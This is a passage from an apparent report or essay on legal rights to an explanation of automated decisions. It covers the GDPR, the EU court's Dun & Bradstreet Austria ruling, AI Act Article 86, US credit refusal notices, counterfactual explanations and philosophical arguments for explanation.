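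The company writes these records too, so they are open to some of the same suspicion as its explanations. But they describe specific events, such as an experiment on a certain date with a certain result, and an authority with access to the data sets can repeat the experiment. If the company has to write them before anyone complains, it also has less chance to tailor them to a particular dispute. A greater weakness is that careful people can document every step and still produce an unfair model. The records would then help the inspector establish what the company knew and why it went ahead, but the inspector would still have to judge whether its reasons were good enough.

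## The right of affected people to an explanation of a decision

An inspector can investigate a credit model without speaking to anyone it scored, but two EU rules give those people rights of their own. The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, entitles them to information about certain automated decisions, and Article 86 of the AI Act entitles them to an explanation from the deployer. Lawyers argued for years about how much the GDPR's rule requires. In a 2025 case about a €10-a-month phone contract, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, answered much of that question.

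### Information about "the logic involved"

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that an organisation makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A typical case is a website refusing a loan without anyone at the bank reviewing the application. Organisations may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

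Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people the right to ask an organisation whether it makes automated decisions about them. If it does, they may obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and be told the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

The GDPR mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision" only in recital 71, which is not binding. Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* describes the dispute that followed. Goodman and Flaxman, and separately Selbst and Powles, argued in 2017 that the binding articles create such a right anyway. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied that they create only a narrower "right to be informed" that a system exists and how it works in general. On the narrow view, the refused loan applicant could get a global explanation, such as that the model counts missed payments, but not a local one, such as that hers lowered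 her score by 40 points.

Both sides had reasonable arguments from the text. Wachter and colleagues pointed out that the European Parliament had tried to put a right to an explanation into a binding article, but the final law left it out. Selbst and Powles argued that information is meaningful only if it means something to the person who receives it, and should at least enable them to use their other rights.

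There was also a gap in who owed the information. One company often calculates a credit score and another decides whether to lend. The first can argue that it doesn't decide anything, and the second that it doesn't know how the first calculated the score. The Court of Justice closed this gap on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, his non-binding opinion on the later phone case, Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) summarises the ruling as holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The agency therefore has to supply the information about its own score.

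### The refused phone contract

The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025) concerns a woman identified as CK. An Austrian mobile phone company refused to conclude or extend a contract with her because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had found her not creditworthy enough to pay €10 a month. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet Austria to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to tell her anything more.

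The company had given her a score and stated that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". The information suggested that her credit standing was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. On 23 October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that the company had broken the GDPR, either by not giving her meaningful information or, at the very least, by not explaining properly why it couldn't.

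That decision was final and enforceable, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, declined to do so. The city thought the company had already done enough, although it had given CK no new information since the ruling. CK then took the city to the Administrative Court of Vienna, which had to decide what the company must hand over.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

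- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that CK received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when a formula treats everyone in their thirties alike.

The expert also wanted the company to give CK a list of the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. Richard de la Tour's opinion describes this as full, non-anonymised information on at least 25 comparable people.

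In February 2022 the Vienna court referred questions to the Court of Justice, including how detailed the information must be and whether it must enable CK to challenge the decision in a "real, profound and promising way". It also asked whether she must be able to find out if the information is true, and what happens if it contains trade secrets or other people's data. The Court of Justice paused the case until it had decided SCHUFA. The Vienna court then maintained its questions because that judgment hadn't answered them.

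### What the company has to explain

The judges began with the word "meaningful", whose equivalents differ between the GDPR's official languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian version uses a word for "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish versions use words that stress importance. In English and German, the word can mean both that people can understand the information and that it has some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It did the same with the equivalents of "logic", which translate as "procedure" in the Czech version and "principles" in the Polish one.

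The judges then considered the purpose of the right. In general, the right of access lets people make sure that data about them are correct and that organisations process them lawfully. Where a decision is fully automated, the judges held in paragraph 55 that the "main purpose" of the information is to enable the person to express a view on the decision and contest it effectively. They added in paragraph 56 that people who can't understand the reasons for a decision before they contest it don't get the full protection those rights are meant to provide.

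From this and recital 71, the Court concluded that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and what result it reached (paragraph 57). They can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data to obtain a specific result, such as a credit profile (paragraph 58). A complex formula on its own is not enough, nor is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible (paragraph 59).

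The judgment largely settles the old dispute in favour of those who thought the right existed. CK can ask for an explanation of her own result. The Court also reasoned much as Selbst and Powles had recommended, by asking what a person needs to use her other rights.

The ruling allows an organisation to explain a decision with a formula if the formula is simple. The refused loan applicant's score was a sum of four numbers, and a letter showing the sum with her own figures and a sentence about each would probably be as good an explanation as possible. A bank whose model has 300 inputs has to explain its decisions differently, since the Court held that complexity doesn't release an organisation from the duty. The person must be able to understand which of her data the organisation used and "how they have been used", in the words of the Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment*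 (2025).

Paragraph 62 suggests one way to do this. The Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and it fits a little awkwardly with the definition four paragraphs earlier. "Had debt taken 30 percent of your income, the bank would have lent" describes what the model does with altered inputs. It could be true of many different models, including some with indefensible rules, so it reveals little about the procedure that produced the refusal.

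A true counterfactual can also mislead. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 32-year-old whose bank tells her that she would get a loan if she had $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000. She will naturally assume that $16,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold when she is 34. With a complex model, both assumptions may be false, and she has no way of knowing.

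Their remedy is an "explanation card", which states how far the counterfactual can be relied on. They built one for a simple model fitted to German credit data. An applicant without savings learns from it that 100 Deutschmarks in a savings account would be enough, as long as she doesn't open a checking account, and that a change in her job or number of dependants might alter the answer. A card like this would suit the Court's stated purpose much better than the counterfactual alone. An applicant who learns that opening an ordinary bank account could lead to her being refused the loan might want to contest that rule.

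### Whether she can check that it is true

The phrase "actually applied" means that the explanation has to be faithful. If software later generates plausible reasons that played no part in the score, the company hasn't explained the procedure it applied. This requirement is stronger than anything in Article 13 of the AI Act, but CK needed some way to enforce it because, according to the Vienna court, she had already received information that contradicted the facts.

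Richard de la Tour proposed a demanding test, under which the information should be complete enough for the person to verify that the method and criteria lead to the result, through an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link". The judges adopted much of his opinion but didn't repeat this test, and they addressed the contradiction in CK's case one issue at a time. Her right to check that the data are correct comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), which give her access to the data themselves. If the company withheld the profile it actually sent to the phone company, she is entitled to that profile too. If that profile differed from the "equal weighting" result, the company has to explain the difference.

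CK can therefore compare her data, her profile and the explanation, and may notice inconsistencies. A false explanation that is consistent with the data and profile is harder to detect. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused her mainly because of her debt, when the model relied mostly on her postcode. Her data are correct, her score is genuine, and nothing she has contradicts the explanation. The expert's list of comparable cases might have exposed the falsehood, but the Court didn't hold that CK must receive such a list. The data protection authority is better placed to find out, because the GDPR lets it demand any information it needs for its work.

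### Trade secrets

The Court held that if a company believes the information it owes contains a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court must then weigh the interests on both sides case by case and decide how much the person may see. Austrian law excluded access "as a rule" where it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR precludes such a provision.

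A company can no longer decide for itself whether its claim to secrecy is valid. The GDPR's recitals already stated that protecting secrets should not result in a refusal of all information. Advocate General Priit Pikamäe had reached a similar view in the SCHUFA case, where he concluded that secrecy could justify withholding the algorithm but never withholding all information.

The arrangement disadvantages people like CK because, as the Vienna court had pointed out, a person who doesn't see the details may be unable to tell whether the explanation is accurate, and so unable to contest the decision properly. A judge who sees the details can check for her whether the company told the truth, but is less able to stand in for her when the aim is to let her argue her case. She may know things about her own life that make a particular factor look absurd, and a judge won't think to ask about them.

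Explaining decisions may conflict with protecting trade secrets less often than companies suggest. Companies usually don't have to disclose the secret most worth protecting, because people aren't entitled to a complex formula. Telling one applicant which of her data counted and what change would have altered the result gives a competitor very little to copy.

### Whether the GDPR right is only a means

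The phrase "main purpose" implies that the right has other purposes too. The Court mentions several: correcting or erasing data, restricting or objecting to their use, going to court and claiming compensation. These are all things a person does with the information. The word "main" is compatible with the view that people are owed an explanation for its own sake, but the Court's reasoning does not depend on that view.

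The right to an explanation doesn't depend on intending to contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) sets no such condition, and the judges never asked whether CK still wanted the phone contract, more than five years after an Austrian court had ruled in her favour. In October 2023, the Court had held in another case that a dental patient could obtain a free copy of his records without giving reasons, even though he wanted them for a claim against his dentist.

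Even if the right to an explanation existed only to help people contest decisions, it would make sense not to require them to give their grounds first. CK can't tell whether she has grounds for a challenge until she has read the explanation, so a company that could demand them first could defeat the right altogether. The lack of such a requirement therefore doesn't show that the law treats the explanation as simply the person's due.

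Richard de la Tour wrote that "meaningful information" must be "understood functionally", and he rejected a duty to disclose the algorithm because people need to understand the information in order to assert their rights. The Court judged adequacy in the same way. This is strong evidence against the idea that people are owed *disclosure* for its own sake, since disclosing the algorithm would then be the most complete way to meet the obligation. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they are owed an *explanation* for its own sake. A bank that answers a customer with a page of equations hasn't shown her much respect, so someone who values explanations as a form of respect would also insist on plain language.

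A further argument for treating explanation as an end in itself is that the Court linked the right to an explanation with the protection of personal data under Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. That article names access to one's data as part of the protection, so access has a constitutional standing that an ordinary procedural aid lacks. But people can have a fundamental right to something because of what it secures, as with a defendant's right to a lawyer. At most, the judgment supports a right that people can use unconditionally but whose stated purposes are practical.

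### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act is titled "Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making", but the GDPR's articles do not use the phrase "right to explanation". Each part of Article 86's first sentence limits or extends the right.

Anyone subject to a decision that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III may ask for an explanation. The list covers uses such as credit scoring, hiring, education, public benefits, policing and migration. Article 86 excludes point 2 of the list, which covers critical infrastructure such as road traffic and the supply of water or electricity. It also excludes systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, so a patient whose doctor relied on a diagnostic device will often have no claim.

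The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must believe that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The applicant can therefore ask the bank for an explanation without first proving discrimination, as long as she believes the refusal harmed her rights. However, she doesn't decide whether its effect was significant.

She asks the bank for an explanation because it is the deployer. The software company, as the provider, owes her nothing under Article 86, even if nobody at the bank understands the model. The bank's only source for an answer may be the company's instructions under Article 13. Those instructions need to cover explanation only "where applicable", so the bank could owe its customers an explanation that the company never equipped it to give.

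The bank owes her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. On the system's role, the bank might say that the score settled the matter, or that an officer weighed it against her savings and her history with the bank. It is less clear what the bank must say about the main elements. If the officer followed the score, the bank might answer that the main element was a score of 450 and that it lends only at 480, which would be accurate but almost useless to her. A court that read "meaningful" as the Court of Justice did in CK's case would probably require the bank to explain how the score was reached. But Article 86 mentions the main elements of the decision and not the logic of the system, so a bank could argue that it doesn't have to.

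Article 86's second and third paragraphs limit the right. The second allows exceptions and restrictions under EU law, or national law that complies with it, which will matter most in policing and migration. The third makes Article 86 a fallback that applies only to the extent that EU law doesn't already provide the right elsewhere, so the applicant may often have a better claim under another law. Besides the GDPR, the EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit gives people a right to a clear explanation of any credit assessment that involves automated processing of their data, and to a review of the decision. The directive requires national rules to apply from 20 November 2026.

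According to recital 171, the purpose of the explanation is to give affected people a basis for exercising their rights. The recital also refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output, but the article omits "mainly". If courts read that word into the article, a bank could avoid the duty to explain by showing that the system's score was only one of several considerations.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
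|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | Decision is solely automated, or another company draws strongly on an automated score | A person may take the decision, using the system's output |
| Systems covered | Any automated processing of personal data | AI systems listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
| Effect on the person | Legal or similarly significant | The same, and the person considers it harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights |
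| Who explains | The organisation responsible for the processing | The deployer |
| What they explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Stated purpose | Mainly to express a view and contest the decision | To provide a basis for exercising rights |

The first row matters most for the refused loan applicant. If her loan officer weighs each case, the decision isn't solely automated and her claim under the GDPR is doubtful. If he approves every score without reading the file, data protection authorities will probably treat his involvement as token and the decision as automated. Article 86 lets her ask for an explanation in either case. Without it, a bank that improved its human oversight would reduce what it had to tell its customers.

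In the second row, the GDPR is broader. It covers any automated calculation with personal data, including one that uses a formula written by a person. The AI Act covers only systems that *infer* how to generate their outputs, so it might not cover a fixed formula that gives a few socio-demographic facts equal weight. CK's case, which did the most to define the right to an explanation in Europe, could therefore fall outside the AI Act's version of that right.

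The right in Article 86 is more plausibly an end in itself than the requirements in Articles 11, 13 and 14. Article 86 specifies who owes the explanation to whom, and doesn't qualify the duty with "sufficiently" or "as appropriate". It isn't attached to a right to contest the decision, so an applicant who wants to contest one has to find grounds in other law. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so its status as a fallback doesn't show that legislators would accept a substitute for explanation.

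The recital, which gives the explanation a practical use, and the condition about harm suggest instead that explanation is a means. An applicant who gets her loan has no claim to an explanation, even though a machine judged her in the same way as the applicants who were refused. This makes sense if the aim is to help people defend themselves, but it would seem arbitrary to someone who thinks people deserve an account whenever a machine judges them. A defender of explanation as an end could answer that only those who bear a burden are owed reasons for it. The text is compatible with that answer, but the recital bases the right on the explanation's practical use.

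### Whether Article 86 applies yet

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, its original date. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Provisions that the amendment didn't postpone keep their existing dates, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

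The right to an explanation covers decisions based on a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", but the rule that makes the listed systems high-risk, Article 6(2), is in one of the postponed sections. On one reading, the right already applies because Annex III is part of the law and identifies the systems covered, so a loan applicant can ask her bank to explain a credit-scoring decision today. On the other reading, no listed system is legally high-risk before 2 December 2027, so the right doesn't yet cover any decisions.

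The amended Article 111(2) supports the second reading and goes further. For high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules begin, the Act applies to "operators", a term that includes deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this means that a bank that keeps an unchanged credit model from 2025 would owe no explanation under Article 86 even in 2028. The recital extends the exemption to later copies of the same model, so a bank that first buys it in 2029 could also be exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

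The amended provisions on dates don't mention Article 86, so the courts will have to decide whether people can enforce it before December 2027. There is some case for saying they can, because legislators postponed the high-risk rules largely because technical standards were late, and a bank doesn't need a European standard to tell a customer why it refused her. But the bank may need information from its supplier, and the duty to provide that information doesn't apply yet. The stronger reading is probably that Article 86 applies but gives few people, if any, a claim they could enforce before December 2027. Until then, people seeking an explanation can rely much more safely on the GDPR and the consumer credit rules.

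### Proposed changes and laws outside the EU

The GDPR right may also change. In November 2025, in a separate part of the same simplification package, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed. Under the new text, a decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. Lenders could then automate more decisions, so more people would need an explanation.

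A second proposal would let organisations refuse a request for access if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The dental patient's request might have been refused on this ground, since he was interested in his treatment and not in how the dentist handled his records. If Parliament and the Council agree to this change, a person's reasons for asking will begin to matter, and the right will look more like a means to particular ends.

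Explanation rights elsewhere differ in their stated purposes. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, includes among its basic principles that affected people should be able to receive a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind an AI system's result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. The Act generally aims to protect people's rights and dignity and to make the country more competitive, and it doesn't tie this principle to an appeal. Colorado passed an AI statute in 2024 and the following year postponed its start to 30 June 2026, amid pressure to rewrite it. As first enacted, the statute required a deployer that made an adverse decision about someone's loan, job or housing to state the principal reasons and how far the AI system had contributed. The same provision required the deployer to let the person correct wrong data and appeal,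 with human review where technically feasible. Colorado's statute therefore ties the reasons to their uses as closely as the Court of Justice did. The Korean principle leaves more room for the view that people are owed an explanation whatever they do with it, because dignity is among the Act's aims.

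## What people can do with an explanation: correct, contest and plan

Laws such as Article 86 and Colorado's statute are based on the assumption that people can act on an explanation. Someone who learns why a lender refused her might correct her data, contest the decision, or plan a change and apply again. She needs different information for each, and a shorter scoring formula makes the differences easier to see.

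Suppose a lender gives applicants 10 points for each thousand euros of monthly income and 2 for each year in their job, deducts 5 for each missed payment, and lends to anyone who scores 40 or more. An applicant earns 3,000 euros a month, has been in her job for four years and has one missed payment on record. She scores 30 + 8 − 5 = 33, so the lender refuses her.

The lender could explain this with a feature attribution. It might compare her with a reference applicant who earns 4,000 euros, has five years in the job and no missed payments, and so scores 50. Of the 17 points between them, she lost 10 for income, 5 for the missed payment and 2 for time in the job. The lender could also give her a counterfactual explanation, and at least three are available:

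| Applicant's details | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| As the lender recorded them | 30 + 8 − 5 = 33 | Refuse |
| Income of 3,700 euros | 37 + 8 − 5 = 40 | Lend |
| Seven and a half years in the job | 30 + 15 − 5 = 40 | Lend |
| Five years in the job and no missed payment | 30 + 10 − 0 = 40 | Lend |
| No missed payment, nothing else changed | 30 + 8 − 0 = 38 | Refuse |

### Which explanation serves which use

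Suppose the missed payment is an error and she paid on time. The surest way for her to find out is to see the record. The attribution would also alert her, because it includes a deduction for something that never happened. But if the lender told her only that an income of 3,700 euros would have been enough, she would have no reason to suspect an error. A lender that reported only single changes would never mention the missed payment, because removing it alone leaves her at 38.

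She would still be refused after the correction, but she would be 2 points short instead of 7. Another year in the job or another 200 euros a month would then be enough. If she had followed advice based on the wrong record, she would have sought a pay rise of 700 euros, so it makes sense to correct the data before planning.

Contesting the rule means arguing that the lender should have decided differently even on accurate data. Suppose she has worked for the same employer for eight years, but the lender restarts the count after parental leave and credits her with only four. If it had counted all eight, she would have scored 30 + 16 − 5 = 41. She has a strong reason to challenge this way of counting, but she can't learn about it from any of the explanations above. The attribution makes time in the job look trivial because it compares her four years with the reference applicant's five. She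 needs to know how the lender defines time in the job and why.

The counterfactuals are the most useful for planning. The attribution shows her that income took the most points off her score, but not how much more she would have to earn.

### When advice on how to pass goes wrong

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017 as something a company could give people without revealing how its model works. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) says these explanations have since become the standard approach in machine learning for helping people understand decisions about them and change future ones.

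Wachter and colleagues treat the search for a counterfactual as a minimisation problem. If *x* is the applicant's data, *f* the model and *y′* the desired output, software looks for altered data *x′* that minimise

λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*).

The first term is large when the altered applicant's output is far from the desired one, and the second is large when the altered applicant differs a lot from the real one. The number λ sets the weight of the first term, and the software raises it until the output is close enough to the desired one. To measure the distance *d*, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each input by how much that input typically varies in the data, then add up the results.

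If incomes typically vary by 1,000 euros and time in the job by three years, a pay rise of 700 euros counts as a change of 0.7 and another three and a half years in the job as about 1.2. The lender would therefore advise the applicant to earn more. If incomes vary by only 500 euros, the same pay rise counts as 1.4, and the lender would advise her to stay in the job longer. The advice changes with the spread of other people's incomes, even though her situation and the lending rule stay the same.

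Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan criticised this approach in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). One of their objections is that a change in an input isn't an action. The applicant can try to increase her income to 3,700 euros by asking for a raise or looking for another job, but a new job at that salary would reset her years in the job to zero. She would then score 37 + 0 − 5 = 32, one point less than when the lender refused her.

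Huang and Grote report that Karimi and colleagues responded to this sort of problem by recommending actions instead of altered data. Their method uses a model of how a person's characteristics affect one another, so it would weigh the lost years against the new salary. But the model needs to be correct, and a lender is unlikely to have a correct one for every applicant.

Barocas and colleagues also object that how much an input typically varies has little to do with how hard it is for a particular person to change that input. A pay rise may be easy for one applicant and impossible for another who cares for a parent. Longer hours may also damage her health, which the lender's formula ignores. To account for all this, the lender would have to ask intrusive questions about her life and then judge what was best for her. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, because the advice is supposed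 to respect her autonomy.

Finally, the model may change before she has followed the advice. If she waits three and a half years and the lender has raised the pass mark to 42, her 40 points won't be enough. The lender could promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, but it would then have to lend to some people whom its newer model classifies as bad risks. It might accept that for six months, but that wouldn't help an applicant who has to wait for years.

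These objections don't undermine the interest in planning itself. In Huang and Grote's summary, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano defend this kind of advice because people can pursue long-term goals only if institutions are regular and understandable enough to plan around. That is a good reason to want reliable advice. If the lender changes its formula every few months, the applicant might benefit more from a more stable formula than from more explanations.

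### Why good advice makes a poor basis for a challenge

Wachter and colleagues also hoped that counterfactuals would help people contest decisions. Huang and Grote examine this claim for fully automated decisions. They define contestability as giving a person information they can use as grounds to demand that a decision be revoked. The information only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, not prove that the decision was wrong.

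A lender who advises a refused applicant treats the refusal as correct, whereas an applicant who contests it suspects an error, which the lender may prefer her not to find. Advice and challenges also depend on different inputs. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a job applicant, Kenji, would have been hired with another year of experience, and would also have been hired if he were white. The first counterfactual is sensible advice, while the second gives him strong grounds for a challenge, even though he can't change his race. Software that looks for the smallest achievable change will give him only the first.

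An employer could avoid this by reporting the effect of every characteristic it is not allowed to use. But discrimination can depend on a combination of characteristics. Being a white man can make a difference even if being white or being a man alone does not. Three yes-or-no characteristics give seven combinations to check, and ten give 1,023.

Many errors have nothing to do with forbidden characteristics. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debt relative to her income. A counterfactual explanation might reveal the error if it happened to mention a required ratio that she knew she already met. Asking her to confirm the record would be simpler and more reliable.

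Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, are more sceptical about explanations as evidence. Suppose an explanation suggests that an applicant would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger loan. That seems absurd, so she might conclude that the model is wrong about her. They prove that even if her intuition is sound, its conflict with the explanation shows at most that the model makes an error somewhere near her case. Most models make errors somewhere, so the lender can admit this and still maintain that it was right to refuse her.

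They propose three better kinds of evidence. The first is an error in the data, provided that correcting it would reverse the decision. The applicant's wrongly recorded missed payment doesn't qualify, because she still scores only 38 even with the record corrected. The second is evidence that the model didn't use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. The third is that equally good models produce different decisions for the same person. Developers can usually use the same data to build many models that perform about equally well overall but differ in this way. If 60 out of 100 such models would reject her application and 40 would approve it, at least 40 must be wrong about what her data warrant. Unless the lender has a reason to prefer its own model, there is at least a 40 percent chance that its decision is wrong.

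Most of this evidence isn't an explanation in the usual sense. She could obtain it by seeing her record, trying other figures in the model, and learning how many rival models would have approved her. But Freiesleben and colleagues set aside challenges to the lender's own principles and ask only whether it has applied them correctly. A woman who objects that the lender shouldn't restart the count after parental leave is challenging the rule itself. An explanation of the rule is useful to her even if the lender applied it correctly, because it shows her what she can object to.

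Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals, with a case worker to help them decide what to ask. The limit is needed because someone with enough answers could copy the model or infer private data. The arrangement would make it harder for the lender to choose a convenient explanation, but it would cost much more than an automatic sentence about income. Huang and Grote also caution against treating counterfactuals as a cheap remedy that works alone.

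### Fifty years of reasons for refusing credit

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to send refused applicants specific reasons, in letters called "adverse action notices". The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, which fills in the details. The lender must give the principal reasons for the refusal and can't simply write that the applicant's score was too low.

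In 1976, the Senate committee that considered lenders' duty to explain their decisions gave several purposes for it. The duty would make lenders less likely to discriminate. It would also show applicants where their credit was weak, which would help them plan, and let them correct any wrong information a lender had relied on. These purposes fit Selbst and Barocas's observation that most legal goals in this area do not concern explanation for its own sake.

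A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a separate notice when a decision rests even partly on a consumer report, such as a credit file. The notice must name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant of her right to get a free copy and dispute mistakes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, notes in *Circular 2023-03* (2023) that this duty applies to employers, landlords and insurers as well as lenders.

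The applicant with 33 points might receive a letter listing insufficient income, a missed payment and a short time in her job. The letter and the notice about her credit file would help her correct her data, since she could learn of the missed payment from the letter and where to dispute it from the notice. They would help less with planning, because the letter needn't state how much more income she needs. If she wants to contest the rule, she learns which factors counted but not why, because the lender doesn't have to justify them. The official commentary on Regulation B, quoted by the Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), a trade body for credit reporting companies, requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons even when the applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness.

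The notices have a mixed record, and vague reasons have been a problem for decades. In a 1983 case against the car lender GMAC, a federal appeals court held that "credit references are insufficient" was not specific enough. Regulation B's sample form lists 23 reasons and leaves space for another, according to JD Supra's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials*. In a 2023 circular, the CFPB warned lenders that ticking a listed reason satisfies the law only if it is specific and was one of the principal reasons for the decision, so a lender whose model relies on unusual data can't just tick the closest one.

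Better evidence exists on the value of correcting records. In a study the Federal Trade Commission reported in 2012, 1,001 consumers checked their credit reports with expert help. About a quarter found an error that might have affected their credit score. After disputes, 13 percent of all participants saw their score change, and about 5 percent improved enough that they might have been offered better terms. As in the example, correcting errors usually made no difference to the terms a person could get. The study doesn't measure what the letters achieve, because not all participants had been refused credit and most applicants don't have expert help.

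In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the view that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even if their algorithms prevent them from identifying those reasons accurately. In effect, lenders could not lawfully use a model to refuse credit if they couldn't explain its refusals. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The National Consumer Law Center's library records that withdrawal but lists none for the CFPB's 2023 circular, which also covers complex models. The duty to give reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, so withdrawing the circular did not exempt lenders that use AI.

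### Whether explanations help people detect errors or appeal

Researchers have studied people who receive advice from AI much more than people who are refused something by it. Studies of people who are refused tend to measure whether the decision feels fair, which is easier to measure than whether anyone catches a mistake.

In *Discrimination Exposed?* (2025), Julian Skirzyński, David Danks and Berk Ustun tested whether people could use explanations to detect discriminatory predictions, and found that participants could not do so reliably. A refused applicant may therefore not recognise unfair treatment even after she sees the reasons.

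Results are more encouraging when people can work through the reasoning themselves. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Spatola in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Those who saw only its answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and kept relying on it after its answers got worse. But a puzzle is easier to check than a credit forecast, as Fok and Weld's account of verifiable explanations implies.

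In 2023 Mireia Yurrita and colleagues gave 267 people a loan scenario and varied whether they received an explanation, whether a human oversaw the decision, and whether they could contest it. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no effect of human oversight. A study summarised in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) found that people considered both human and machine decisions fairer when they received clear, individual reasons.

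These findings could count against explanations as well as for them. If a convincing reason makes a wrong refusal feel fair, the applicant may not appeal when she should. A useful experiment would include both right and wrong refusals and count the appeals against each. Explanations would help if they led more wrongly refused people to appeal and win, without a similar rise in hopeless appeals. None of the studies described here measured this.

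Offering an appeal doesn't necessarily make people feel better about a decision. In a 2020 experiment on social media moderation, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues compared several appeal designs with no appeal. None of the designs made people see the system as fairer or more accountable, or feel more in control.

The best evidence that explanations have a practical benefit concerns planning. In 2019 Shagun Jhaver and colleagues analysed 32 million posts on the discussion site Reddit and found that users who received an explanation when a post was removed were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from human moderators. The study wasn't a controlled experiment, and moderators may have chosen to explain themselves to the users most likely to improve. The result also may not apply where an explanation is harder to act on, since following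 a posting rule is much easier than earning another 700 euros a month.

### Vredenburgh's argument from self-advocacy

*The Right to Explanation*, by the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022), makes the best-known argument that people have a moral right to be able to do these things, and therefore a right to explanation. It begins with Washington, D.C., which introduced a complex and secret model in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. Teachers lost their jobs partly because of its scores and could not find anyone to explain why. One of their colleagues, Sarah Bax, asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure they couldn't explain.

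Vredenburgh relies on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of rights, in which a right limits what powerful people may decide. Such a limit must protect an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose a burden that is tolerable to everyone it affects.

The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", a group of abilities people need to look after themselves within an institution. They must be able to represent their interests when others make the rules, plan around existing rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. These abilities matter most in institutions that people can't reasonably avoid and where others have authority over them, such as courts, welfare offices and many employers. Vredenburgh argues that such institutions can't be fair or legitimate unless the people subject to them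 can advocate for themselves.

The second condition is close to the replacement question, and Vredenburgh tests it with the case of Kyle Behm. Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs in the United States and was rejected each time after a personality test. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father filed a discrimination complaint. Nobody had explained the rejections to Behm, so evidence appears to have been enough to contest them.

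Vredenburgh replies that Behm's father was a retired lawyer, and that most people in Behm's position wouldn't have seen that a low score pointed to discrimination. They would also need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant to the job, because they would have to dispute that claim. Huang and Grote reach a similar conclusion about counterfactuals. Even if Behm had learned that a better test result would have got him an interview, he would still have had to show that his illness caused the low score and didn't affect his work.

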